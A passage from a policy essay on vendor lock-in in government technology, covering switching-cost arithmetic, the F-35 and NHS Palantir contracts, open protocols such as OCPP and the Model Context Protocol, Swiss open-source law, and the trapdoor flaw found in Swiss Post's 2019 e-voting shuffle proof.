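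Williamson acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities. Later studies, which Crocker and Masten review, were more favorable to franchise bidding. Robin Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities and found adequate competition for most franchises and generally reasonable service and price increases. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 communities had not renewed with the incumbent. But when he compared renewed franchises with new ones, only two of the six terms he examined, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service, differed significantly. Cable companies seem to have used little of the power that near-certain renewal gave them. Zupan's explanations include penalty clauses, the companies' concern for their reputations and the possibility that a city would run the service itself.

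Bidding can also work for a complicated service. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* examines a thirty-year deal to run and renew London Underground's power network, and reports none of Oakland's problems. But power distribution is a mature technology, and the contract does not come up for renewal for decades. A benefits system is more like cable television in 1970, because its rules may change with every budget.

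### What an incumbent can charge

Suppose a benefits system is up for a four-year renewal, and a rival would run an equivalent one for 10 million a year. Switching would cost the agency a one-time 12 million in data transfer, retraining and delay. Leaving would therefore cost 4 × 10 + 12 = 52 million over the four years, so the incumbent can charge up to 13 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. If the switching cost falls to 4 million, leaving costs 44 million and the ceiling drops to 11 million a year. These sums treat money paid in the fourth year as worth the same as money paid today.

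In general, the ceiling is the rival's yearly price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years. The length of the renewal therefore matters too:

| Switching cost (millions) | Ceiling, 2-year renewal (millions a year) | Ceiling, 4-year renewal (millions a year) | Ceiling, 8-year renewal (millions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 |

Extra bidders still help at renewal, as they do in a first tender. If a new bidder offers 9 million when the best rival offer was 10 million, the four-year ceiling falls from 13 million to 12 million. But the gap of 3 million between the incumbent and its best rival remains.

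A vendor may charge less than the ceiling, as the cable companies apparently did, perhaps because it wants other government work. A rival may also bid below its costs if it expects to be hard to remove once it has the contract. But officials fear a failed migration, and a one-in-five chance of a failure costing 20 million adds 4 million to the expected cost of leaving and another million a year to the ceiling. The vendor can also exploit its position without charging more, by responding slowly to fault reports or refusing to hand over logs, as long as putting up with this costs the agency less than leaving.

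### Where the cost of switching comes from

The table below divides the 12 million among five sources. The amounts are invented, but most large software systems have all five.

| Source | Cost (millions) | Openness rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting records from the vendor's data format | 3 | Open protocol, if it covers stored records |
| Rebuilding interfaces with other systems | 3 | Open protocol |
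| Replacing software that the licence lets only the vendor change | 2 | Open design |
| Retraining staff | 2 | None, if the software changes |
| Rediscovering what the vendor's engineers never wrote down | 2 | None |

Even if the first three costs disappeared, 4 million would remain and the incumbent could still charge 11 million a year. An open design could reduce lock-in further where the agency is happy with the software and unhappy only with the firm, because a new company could take over the existing code and caseworkers would keep the screens they know.

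Undocumented knowledge is the hardest part of lock-in to remove. A new engineer may find a line of code that skips the income check for certain widows, but she cannot tell from the code whether an earlier programmer made a mistake or was carrying out a court ruling. She can ask the vendor's staff, if they still work there and have any reason to help.

An open tender gives the agency its best chance to demand formats, interfaces and licences that will remove these costs, but the tender does not remove any of them by itself. Publishing the signed contract also helps later rivals see when it ends and what they would inherit.

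### Terms that keep a way out

The agency can also pay a second supplier to do part of the work, so that another firm always knows the system. In the example, a standby firm that cut the switching cost from 12 million to 4 million would lower the ceiling by 2 million a year, so the agency could justify paying it up to that amount each year. This is easier for parts that a buyer orders by the thousand than for a single national database, where two firms would duplicate much of each other's work.

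Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the agency, but not to the public, if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This gives the agency little protection against a vendor that doubles its price, unless the agreement makes that a ground for release, which few vendors would accept. The deposit may also be years out of date, or lack the tools needed to turn the code into a working program, so the agency should have someone regularly build the system from the deposit.

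Another remedy is for the government to buy rights in the technical data (the drawings, manuals and code) that another firm would need to maintain the product. In US defence contracts, these rights depend largely on who paid for development. The government normally gets broad rights in work it funded entirely, and much narrower ones in what a company developed at its own expense.

The F-35 fighter is the standard example of a buyer failing to secure rights at the start. When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin in 2001, it made the company responsible for the whole system's performance and did not obtain much of the data needed to maintain the aircraft. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the failure to secure the data a "serious mistake" and said the approach created a perpetual monopoly. The Government Accountability Office reported that year that the aircraft could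 fly missions only about 55% of the time. It listed missing technical data among the causes, along with shortages of spare parts and delays in setting up military repair depots.

Lockheed and its subcontractors are entitled to keep designs they paid for and never agreed to sell. The Pentagon's mistake was waiting to ask for the data until it had awarded the contract and Lockheed had no competitor. In 2001, when Boeing was competing for the same contract, the Pentagon could have made both companies put a price on the data. Buying every drawing would also have been wasteful, and modular defence systems let the buyer concentrate on the connections between parts.

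An exit plan sets out who will transfer what at the end of the contract, how long the transfer will take and what the vendor may charge for helping. Britain's model contract for large government services requires the vendor to write one soon after work begins. A plan that nobody has rehearsed is weak evidence that the transfer will work. The agency could test the plan each year by giving an outside firm a copy of the system filled with invented records and seeing whether the firm can run it.

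Short contracts are a remedy for lock-in only if rivals have a fair chance at renewal. Williamson grants that short terms let the buyer deal with surprises as they arise, and that a firm facing another tender soon has a reason to behave well. But when switching costs are high, a short renewal raises the yearly ceiling, as the table of ceilings shows, and brings the next renegotiation closer. A short first contract also gives the vendor less time to recover what it spent on specialised equipment. Crocker and Masten point out that suppliers are also at risk, because a buyer can force worse terms on a firm whose investment is useless to anyone else. Agencies should therefore reduce switching costs before they shorten their contracts.

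### Palantir and the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is now trying to leave a contract of this kind. Its Federated Data Platform uses software from the American company Palantir to link patient and hospital data across health trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. Palantir began working on the NHS's COVID-19 data in 2020 for a nominal £1 and stayed on under paid contracts. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, put the platform out to tender in 2023. During the competition, it paid Palantir about £25 million, without a tender, to keep the existing tools running and prepare to move them to the new platform. Palantir won the platform contract in November 2023, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

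NHS England published the contract in December 2023 with roughly 400 of its nearly 600 pages blacked out, including much of the part on protecting personal data. Outsiders could learn how long the deal would last and the most it could cost, but much less about what Palantir had promised to do.

The best-known exit term in Palantir's NHS contract was a break clause at the end of the initial term in early 2027. Reuters reported in June that the government was conducting a full review of the contract (*UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause*, 2026). MPs had called reliance on the company a weakness (Constantin, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, 2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029, and that the tender for its replacement would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months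 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026).

At that pace, the NHS would have had to start a tender in the summer of 2025 to have a new supplier by early 2027. When the review became public, ministers could still leave the contract under the break clause, but they no longer had time to choose a new supplier first.

Part of the case for the extension is that ending the contract in 2027 would have taken tools away from hospitals with nothing ready to replace them. Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". NHS England credits the platform with more operations and quicker discharges, and says that Palantir may use the data only on its instructions. Palantir also won the work in a competition, which many government suppliers never face.

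*Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) reports that some MPs and medics dispute that the platform is worth the money. An independent review led by Imperial College London could help settle this, but Stan notes that its final report is due in 2029, well after the tender begins. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) complains in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir its contract was ending and chose to continue it. Publishing the code or the contract would not address objections to the politics of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, which feature in *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026).

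Both sides' arguments hold even if the platform works well. The more useful it is, the more heavily hospitals will rely on it in their daily routines, and the more it will cost to leave.

The new timetable is tight as well. The contract now runs until March 2029 and could have run until 2031, according to *Deep Dive* (The Bear, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter post that cites the Guardian. An 18-month tender that starts in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to move the hospitals. One that starts in October 2027 would finish after the contract had ended. Ministers may then consider another extension, for the same reason as before.

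Frith said the new tender would focus on open standards and avoid locking the NHS into "any single technology". He did not say whether Palantir may bid. If it does, it will know the hospitals and their data better than any other bidder. The NHS could narrow that advantage by choosing the standards before the tender opens and having Palantir adopt them during the extension, while its engineers are still there to explain how the current system works.

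## Open protocols: published connection rules that let a buyer change suppliers

Frith promised that the next NHS tender would focus on open standards. That commits future vendors to very little, because firms use the phrase for almost any interface with a public manual, and a vendor can rewrite its manual a year after publishing it. Four tests help buyers tell whether a protocol will let them change suppliers.

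### The four tests

- *The full specification is public.* If the vendor keeps even one message type private, a rival's product may fail whenever that message arrives.
- *Anyone may implement it without permission.* A patent holder who can refuse a licence can also choose who competes.
- *No single firm controls changes.* Otherwise the owner can alter the rules just as a competitor catches up.
- *Anyone can test conformance.* Without a test, a buyer has only the supplier's word that its product follows the rules.

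An open protocol covers the messages between programs, but not the programs themselves. The rules for email are public, for example, but Microsoft keeps the code of its Exchange mail server private. Conversely, a firm can publish all its source code while the program stores its records in an undocumented format. A programmer could work out the format from the code, but could have to do it again after the next update.

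An interface that one vendor publishes and controls fails the third test, however good its documentation. For years Twitter let outside developers build apps on its published interface. In January 2023 it cut off the apps that competed with its own, including some that were more than ten years old. A government department can ask for a contractual notice period, which the app makers did not have, but the vendor still decides what the new interface will be.

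### Replacing one part of the sewage network

In the health ministry's sewage network, each sensor puts its reading in a message. A server collects and stores the messages and passes them to the warning model. The message format has to carry everything that a stranger's product would need:

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Plant 14 | The model assigns the reading to the wrong district |
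| Time of sampling | 6 January, 07:00 | A late message looks like a new rise |
| Amount and unit | 400 copies per litre | A model that expects copies per millilitre reads the figure as a thousand times too high |
| Detection limit | 50 copies per litre | A zero could mean no virus or too little to detect |
| Status | Valid sample | A clogged sensor looks like a healthy town |

Suppose the ministry wants to replace only its sensors. It puts the specification in the tender, and firms can build to it without asking the incumbent for anything. The winner's sensor then has to pass a test using trial messages, including a failed sample and a reading below the detection limit. For a few weeks the ministry runs the old and new sensors side by side. If their readings agree, it connects the new ones to the server and removes the old ones, without changing the server or the model. Replacing the model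 is similar, except that the ministry can replay last winter's stored messages through the new one before relying on it.

The side-by-side run is necessary because a message can be correct in every field and still be misleading. Suppose the sewage contains 1,000 copies of the virus per litre. The old sensor catches 40% of them and reports 400, while the new one catches 20% and reports 200. If the model raises the alarm at 300, the alarm stops on the day of the swap, although the amount of virus is the same. The format could include a field for the share each sensor catches, so that the model can correct for it, but whoever writes the specification has to think of this.

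A shared format also reduces the number of connections firms have to build. Connecting five makes of sensor to four models could take 20 converters, one for each pair. With a common format, each product needs only one connection, for a total of nine. In the earlier renewal example, converting records and rebuilding interfaces made up half of the 12 million cost of switching.

If the ministry releases the messages as well as the format, outsiders can learn something about the model too. Suppose that until November every reading above 300 raised the warning level, and that in December readings of 450 did not. Outsiders could then infer that someone had changed the threshold or the model, even if no update notice mentioned it. This inference is easy with a single threshold and much harder with a model that combines twenty inputs. The messages also won't show how a sensor turns its raw signal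 into a count, or why the firm made the change.

The buyer has to decide which connections between components must follow published rules. If one firm sells the server and the model as a single product, the messages between them stay inside that product. Outsiders can't read them, and the buyer can't replace the model without also replacing the server.

### Modular weapons

The Pentagon has been trying to draw such boundaries since 1994, when its acquisition chief told officials to use open standards in weapon electronics wherever practical. Congress later made the policy law in Section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires defence programmes to use a "modular open system approach" to the "maximum extent practicable". Buyers must be able to add, remove or replace major components throughout a weapon's life. The connections between components must follow widely supported standards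 where suitable ones exist. Otherwise the contractor can deliver a machine-readable description of its interface, with documentation of what each field means.

Not all of these interfaces pass the four tests. In December 2024 Congress gave the Secretary of Defense a year to publish the standards used in contracts, but he can exempt individual contracts. A company that receives a contractor's interface description from the government may not pass it on without authorisation. The Pentagon can therefore gain the ability to change suppliers without the public learning anything about the interface. That is probably the right compromise for a missile, but it would be a poor model for a benefits system.

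GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programmes that began after Congress passed the requirement. Fourteen reported using a modular approach to some extent. None of the 20 could produce a formal analysis of the approach's costs and benefits. Only four used their requests for proposals to tell bidders which components, at a minimum, had to be replaceable.

In two missile programmes, the choice of a modular design depended heavily on who was in charge. The Navy and the Air Force are each adapting the same older missile, which homes in on enemy radar. Navy officials decided that a modular design would cost too much and take too long, and could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force team first proposed repackaging the Navy's version in a different shape. Its leadership rejected the proposal because every later upgrade would have required reworking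 a proprietary design, and it paid for a modular design instead. The Air Force expects to spend more now and less on each upgrade. If both missiles get several upgrades, their costs will allow an unusually good comparison of the two approaches.

Officials planned a modular design for the B-52 bomber's new radar, but dropped it after estimating that it would add $40 million to $60 million to the cost of a radar already in production. The programme fell ten months behind anyway, because of test failures and other problems. The decision may have been right, but officials based it on an informal analysis, even though the radar is meant to serve until 2050 and beyond. The purchase can account for as little as 30% of a weapon's lifetime cost, and most of the savings from a modular design would come after the purchase.

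Some programs have strong reasons to avoid modularity. The Space Force skipped it for a pair of weather satellites because no one would upgrade them after launch. Pentagon research officials replied that other satellites could have reused the parts. Defenders of modularity also point to the P-8A patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems, where Pentagon cost analysts say open designs saved money on upgrades. Officials offered these examples to auditors, and the Pentagon has no agreed method for checking them.

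A defence representative told GAO in June 2026 that the Pentagon was not working on one either. By August the Pentagon had carried out three of GAO's 14 recommendations. It also plans to stop setting modularity requirements in its own policy and to rely on leaders to make their expectations clear. The law still applies, and the Air Force missile shows that a determined leader can get results. But the next leader may care less, and modular design is expensive to add later if a programme skips it at the start.

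### Electric vehicle chargers

A public charger needs a company to run it remotely, take payments and notice when it breaks. The Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP) defines the messages between the charger and that company's server. The charger identifies itself, reports whether it is free or faulty, and sends meter readings during a charge. The server can start or stop a session and send new software. To change companies, the owner enters a new server address and new security credentials in the charger. If only the outgoing company has the password for those settings, the owner still needs that company's help.

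In 2021 Congress set aside $5 billion for chargers along American highways. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (2023) sets the technical rules, which aim to create a national network whose chargers work on the same software platforms from state to state. It required chargers to conform to the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP) 2.0.1 by 28 February 2024, and to be able to switch network companies securely without any change of hardware. Both requirements were still in the regulation when CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, last checked the text in February 2026. States must also publish the number of bids they received and the proposed contract with the winner. The public can see operators' quarterly reports on errors and outages only in aggregated, anonymised form.

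The best test of such a rule is a supplier's bankruptcy or sudden exit. In October 2024, the charging company Enel X Way left North America and was shutting down all its software there, according to electrive's *Enel X Way North America ceases operations* (2024). Owners of its JuiceBox chargers could still charge a car, but customers reported that the online services had already stopped working. Zak Lefevre, head of the rival firm ChargeLab, said in Canary Media's *Enel X Way abandoned its US EV charging customers. What happens next?* that moving the chargers to another company would be difficult because most of them did not use OCPP, or at least not a version that ChargeLab could easily connect to. Lefevre was hoping to win these customers, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to serve them.

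The federal programme has produced less evidence because it has built few stations. About 183 had opened by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Programs* (2026). That was roughly one in 440 of the country's 80,479 public charging stations. By the end of 2025, states had signed agreements for $1.4 billion of the $4.2 billion available to them. The Trump administration froze new funding early that year and reopened it in August under new guidance, in which FHWA said it was also reviewing its existing regulations. In January 2026 a federal court barred the administration from withholding the money for reasons outside the law and regulations. Congress then moved about $880 million to other transport programmes. In November Senate Republicans proposed to take back nearly $2 billion more, according to Sierra Club's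 *Senate Republicans Seek to Again Raid States’ Coffers & Threaten EV Charging* (2026).

These cuts limit the reach of the OCPP rule, which applies only to chargers built with certain federal funds. But other large buyers also support the protocol. California requires OCPP certification for fast chargers in one of its own funding schemes, according to CALeVIP's *Open Charge Point Protocol Certification*.

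OCPP does fairly well on the four tests. Its specification is free to download, and laboratories can certify products under the *Certification Procedure* (2026) of the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group. The alliance controls changes to the protocol through a board of five companies, which represent all the members. OCPP is now also an international standard. According to the standard's foreword, national committees voted on it under a fast-track procedure of the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the alliance kept the copyright (IEC, 2024).

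### The Model Context Protocol

AI models increasingly work as agents, which look things up and carry out tasks in other software. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of a model and a database. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common format for these connections.

The database's owner runs a small program, called a server, that lists the tools it offers. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The AI application and the server first exchange the protocol versions and features they support. The application then fetches the list of tools and gives it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

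A benefits agency could make income records available through an open protocol and later replace the AI model without rebuilding the connection. It would still have to test the new model, because two models with the same tools may open different records. An auditor could use a log of the messages to see which records the model opened and when. The log would not show why the model opened them or how it interpreted them.

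OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, announced support for MCP in spring 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. Use of the protocol has grown quickly, but that growth is little evidence that any buyer has changed suppliers because of it.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, where large sponsors have seats, handles budgets and membership, but the project's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Anyone can propose a change. Core maintainers from several companies decide on it, and the lead maintainers can veto their decision. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers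 were the two Anthropic engineers who had created the protocol.

MCP therefore formally passes the third test, and rivals have a real part in changing it. But the veto over changes mattered more than ownership, and Anthropic's engineers held that veto at the handover. An agency that depends on MCP should keep track of who holds the posts with veto power. MCP did less well on conformance, because official tests arrived well after the protocol was in wide use. Until then, it was hard to check a supplier's claim that its product supported MCP.

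### Open on paper, closed in practice

A vendor can follow a protocol and still lock in its customers by adding its own extensions. OCPP, a protocol for electric car chargers, has a message type that can carry any data a manufacturer chooses. If the manufacturer puts its fault diagnosis there, a new company taking over the network can charge cars but can't see why a charger keeps failing. A good reason to allow extensions is that firms need somewhere to try out new features, the best of which can go into the protocol's next version. The buyer can protect itself by requiring every function it needs to work with the extensions switched off.

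Optional features limit a buyer's choice of products even when no supplier is trying to lock buyers in. Suppose a buyer relies on three options, and 70% of products support each one, independently of the others. Only 0.7³, or about 34%, of the products will support all three. Standards bodies respond by grouping the options into named sets and certifying each set separately, so buyers have to ask for the right certificate. Draft charger requirements from the State of Oregon have a research institute check whether a product holds the alliance's advanced security certificate. For the more basic requirement that the charger can operate with OCPP 2.0.1, the manufacturer's own statement is enough.

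A government can also fix a standard in law just before the market moves on. The 2023 charger regulation requires a plug called CCS on every fast-charging port. Within four months, Ford and General Motors announced that they would switch to Tesla's smaller plug. The regulation also specifies OCPP 2.0.1, but a newer version has since been published as an international standard (Open Charge Alliance, *OCPP 2.1 edition 1 is now officially published by IEC*, 2025). Supporters of fixed standards answer that stations may add other plugs and that manufacturers need a stable target. MCP shows the drawback of changing a standard quickly. In March 2025 its maintainers added a way to send requests in batches, and in June they removed it. An agency with a ten-year contract would do better with a standard that changes slowly, provided that the contract sets dates for reviewing the version.

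Large vendors often dominate the committees that write standards, since they can afford to send engineers to every meeting. Defence officials also told GAO that many open standards come from company consortia that charge a licence fee, which is hardest on small programmes. The usual argument for vendor involvement is that a standard will fail if the firms that have to build it stay away, and that those firms know what works. Users who dislike a standard can copy the specification and develop their own version only if the licence allows it. The Open Charge Alliance publishes its certification procedure under a licence that forbids altered versions. This prevents a confusing spread of rival editions, but dissatisfied users can then only try to persuade the alliance to make changes. Public buyers could join the committees themselves.

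### When the protocol watches the public

Cities took charge of one controversial protocol, the Mobility Data Specification, which the Los Angeles Department of Transportation created in 2018 for rental scooters and bikes. To get a permit, a company had to report where its vehicles were parked and the start, end and route of every trip. The city wanted to limit the number of scooters, enforce parking rules and check that companies served poorer neighbourhoods. In 2019 the specification moved to the Open Mobility Foundation, which public agencies govern.

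Under the protocol, every company reported in the same format, so the city could admit a new operator without building a new system. But the common format also let the city combine the movements of all the companies' riders in one database. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that trip records can identify people even without names. If someone rides from the same house to the same clinic every Tuesday morning, a neighbour could probably identify them. Uber refused to hand over live data from its Jump scooters and bikes, and in 2019 the city suspended its permit.

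City officials replied that they collected no names and that companies using public streets for profit should account for their vehicles. In 2020 the two groups helped scooter riders sue the city. The riders lost, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the decision, holding that the riders had knowingly given their location to the scooter companies and so could not expect it to stay private from the city. The ruling concerned the US Constitution and did not settle whether the city needed so much data. The foundation has since published a privacy guide, and a later version of the specification lets a city publish a list of the data fields it requires. A city can use the list to ask for less data, and residents can at least see what it asks for.

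The privacy problem came from the data the designers chose to put in the messages, and they could have chosen differently. Some contact-tracing protocols, for instance, kept the record of people's encounters on their own phones. Los Angeles could have enforced a limit on scooters with an hourly count for each neighbourhood, and dealt with a scooter blocking a wheelchair ramp using its parked location, without knowing the route anyone had ridden.

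## Open designs: who inspects published code and what they have found

The doctor needs the design of the sewage network's model, and somebody who can understand it, to learn how the model turns readings into a warning level. Some governments now tell their agencies to publish code, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone reads it.

### What counts as an open design

A software design is mainly source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a running program. Vendors of closed software usually deliver only the running program. A complete publication also includes build instructions and a list of the outside components the program needs. A hardware design consists of circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings, a parts list and the software inside the device. Hardware costs more to inspect because an engineer who doubts a sewage sensor has to build or buy one, while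 anyone with a suitable computer can compile a published program. The drawings also won't show whether the factory used a cheaper filter than the design specifies.

Whether published code is an open design depends on its licence. The Swiss government's purchasing office, the Bundesamt für Bauten und Logistik, gives officials a test in *Beschaffung von Software und Art. 9 EMBAG* (2025). A licence is not open-source if it withholds any of the necessary rights, such as the right to change the code or pass it on. The office warns about labels such as "Business Source License", which sound open but may not be. Code on those terms is only source-available. Researchers can find faults in it as easily as in open-source code, but a rival firm can't take it over, so publishing it does little to help an agency leave its vendor.

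Under a confidentiality agreement, the owner shows the code to reviewers who promise to keep quiet about it, at least for a time. This can let them see material that no firm would publish. But the owner knows who is looking, and the public learns of a fault only when the agreement allows it.

### Duties to publish and duties to encourage

Switzerland has an unusually strong law on publishing government source code. Article 9 of EMBAG (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über den Einsatz elektronischer Mittel zur Erfüllung von Behördenaufgaben*, 2023) requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they write or commission, and to let anyone use, develop and share it without a licence fee. The law took effect on 1 January 2024, after 12 years of lobbying by a parliamentary group, according to Stürmer and Koch's *The new Swiss Open Source Law*. It follows the principle of the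 FSFE's "Public Money? Public Code!" campaign that taxpayers should be free to use software they have paid for. The law does not bind the cantons, which run Swiss elections.

The purchasing office reads the two exceptions, for security and for the rights of third parties, narrowly. The security exception applies only if publication would put public security at lasting, concrete and substantial risk, for instance by revealing how a program detects fraud. A general fear that open code is less safe does not count. The cost of publishing and a belief that nobody will want the code don't count either, because parliament struck those grounds from the bill. If only one part is sensitive, officials should split it off or publish it later.

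The third-party exception matters most for vendors. Suppose an agency buys a standard case-management product for 5 million francs and pays the vendor another million to write a module that calculates a new allowance. The product can stay closed because the vendor already owned it, but the module has to be public, and the agency may not sign the module's copyright over to the vendor to avoid publishing it. Someone refused the allowance could then check the formula, but she could not check for errors in how the closed product stores her income before the module reads it.

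The law also lets agencies choose a closed product. A vendor that sells the allowance calculation as an ordinary feature of its standard product may never have to show it to anyone. The purchasing office concedes that it is often hard to distinguish configuring a product from developing software. The federal guidance defines software broadly, including even small scripts and macros.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a much weaker rule in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Article 41 has "open source first" in its title, but its text, reproduced in CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026), would only require the EU and its member states to take measures "to encourage" public bodies to use open components in their cloud and AI systems. They could weigh this against functionality, security, total cost and any other objective criterion they can justify. Article 42 would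 require a body that releases its software under an open licence to do so through a catalogue connected to the EU's, but it would not require any body to release software.

CNLL represents French open-source companies, which would gain from a stricter rule, but the wording supports its complaint. CNLL also points out that French law has used the same verb since 2016, and that the state has kept signing large contracts for closed software. The Commission presents open source chiefly as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers, which a government could achieve without any outsider reading the code.

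Switzerland has a separate and stricter rule for online voting. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains that the ordinance in force in 2019 required public review of any voting system used above a certain scale. The code had to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet", and anyone could examine it, run it and publish studies of it. The ordinance granted these rights only for "ideational purposes" (roughly, non-commercial ones), so strictly speaking it required only that the code be source-available.

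| Rule | What it requires | How a public body can avoid publishing |
|---|---|---|
| EMBAG, Article 9 | Publish code the body writes or commissions, under an open licence | Show that third-party rights or security prevent it, or buy a standard product |
| Swiss e-voting ordinance (as of 2019) | Publish the voting system's code and let anyone study it | Keep online voting below the set scale |
| Proposed EU act, Article 41 | Encourage the use of open components in cloud and AI | No duty to publish |
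| Proposed EU act, Article 42 | Use a connected catalogue when releasing open-source software | Decide not to release it |

### How much code has come out

The *OSS-Katalog* on opensource.admin.ch, the Swiss government's catalogue of software published since EMBAG took effect, had 88 entries by 23 April 2026. Of these, 46 are components and examples with names beginning "jeap" or "jme", all from one federal IT office. The rest include map software for the army, a tool for assessing trees from aerial data, and the wallet app for Switzerland's electronic identity. No entry is recognisably a program that decides claims or assesses taxes. One entry, a research tool called GraphoPy, isn't an open design because its licence forbids commercial use.

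The catalogue is incomplete. Brian (2025), in *Publiccode.yml*, counted more than 300 federal repositories (online stores of code) across more than 40 accounts on the hosting site GitHub, with no central overview. Some of that code is probably older than the law. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Open Source Software (OSS)*, each authority is responsible for publishing its own code and may choose the platform. Neither count includes software that agencies wrote but did not publish, so neither measures compliance with the law. Older systems may stay closed for a long time. The *Open Source Strategie BACS* of the Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit, the federal cybersecurity office, makes publication the default for new software and voluntary for existing applications.

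The slides for *Viel Public Money wenig Public Code*, a 2025 talk at the FrOSCon conference, report that German authorities commissioned 196 of 968 software contracts as open source. The authorities had published the code from 74 of those 196, or about 38%. Some of the other projects may have been unfinished.

Publishing takes work, which explains part of the shortfall. In an interview for Linux Foundation Europe's *Transforming Government IT* (2024), Matthias Stürmer, a Swiss professor who supports the law, said staff have to search the code for passwords, check the licence of every component and decide who will look after the project. An agency doing this for the first time may well decide it isn't worth the effort. Agencies can also take down code they have published, as NHS England has done.

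### The Swiss Post code of 2019

Switzerland has experimented with online voting since 2004. By 2019, four cantons were using a system from Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, which had bought the technology from a Spanish firm, Scytl. The version in use was certified for up to half of the voters. Swiss Post wanted to replace it with one that could serve all voters, which required "complete verifiability" under the ordinance. This meant that auditors had to be able to confirm the result from mathematical proofs, even if all but one of the server-side components were compromised.

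The government invited hackers to attack the new system between 25 February and 24 March 2019. Swiss Post also made the code available, but researchers had to sign an agreement not to publish any flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Someone whose last exchange was on 12 March would have had to stay silent until late April, about three weeks before the next national vote. Each new message from Swiss Post would have restarted the 45 days.

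The code soon leaked. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague never enrolled in the programme. They downloaded an unofficial copy, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. On 12 March, 15 days after the test began, their paper *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) showed that the new system would let an insider change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had found the same flaw independently.

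### What the shuffle proof was meant to show

If officials decrypted online votes in the order they arrived, they could tell who had voted for whom. So before decryption, the votes pass through a series of servers. Each server shuffles the list and re-encrypts every vote, so that it looks different but contains the same choice. As long as one server keeps its new order secret, nobody can trace a vote back to a voter.

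The same disguise would hide a theft, since every vote leaves the server looking different anyway. Each server therefore has to supply a shuffle proof, which shows that the votes coming out are the ones that went in, without revealing the new order. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The server fixes its new order in a commitment, the digital sealed envelope described earlier.
2. It receives a random number x that it could not have predicted. The incoming votes get the weights x, x², x³ and so on.
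3. It seals these weights, rearranged to match the new order, in another envelope.
4. It proves that this envelope contains exactly the right weights in the promised order.
5. It raises each outgoing vote to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and proves that the product equals the one for the incoming votes. It does this on the encrypted votes, so nobody sees them.

The system represents each candidate by a prime number. Suppose four people vote 2, 2, 3 and 7, and x is 2 (a real x would be enormous). The weights are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the incoming product is 2² × 2⁴ × 3⁸ × 7¹⁶, or 2⁶ × 3⁸ × 7¹⁶. A dishonest server changes the second vote to 3, which makes candidate 3 the winner. For simplicity, assume the votes stay in the same order. The outgoing product is then 2² × 3¹² × 7¹⁶, and the proof fails because this differs from the incoming product.

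To get away with it, the server needs other weights in step 5:

| Vote in | Vote out | Honest weight | False weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

With the false weights, the outgoing product is 2⁶ × 3⁰ × 3⁸ × 7¹⁶, which matches. The stolen vote has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the product. These weights would fail step 4, so the server has to use the honest weights there and the false ones in step 5, and present both as coming from the same envelope.

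### The trapdoor

A sound commitment prevents the server from changing the content it committed to. In the simplest case, the commitment is a number C = Hʳ × Gᵃ, where a is the content, r is a random number that hides it, and H and G are public. As long as nobody knows how H and G are related, the server cannot open C as anything but a.

Suppose the server knows that G = H⁵. If it seals a = 2 with r = 10, then C = H¹⁰ × H¹⁰ = H²⁰. Later it can present the content as 3 and the random number as 5, because H⁵ × H¹⁵ is also H²⁰. No auditor can tell which value the server put in the envelope. The secret exponent, here 5, is called a trapdoor.

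Scytl's program had each mixing server generate its own H and G by raising a known number to random powers. Anyone who kept those powers could work out the trapdoor. The count was therefore secure only if the server erased the powers from memory, and no outsider could check that it had. To demonstrate the problem, Lewis, Pereira and Teague published false proofs that passed the system's own verification even though the votes had been changed from 2, 2, 3, 7 to 2, 3, 3, 7.

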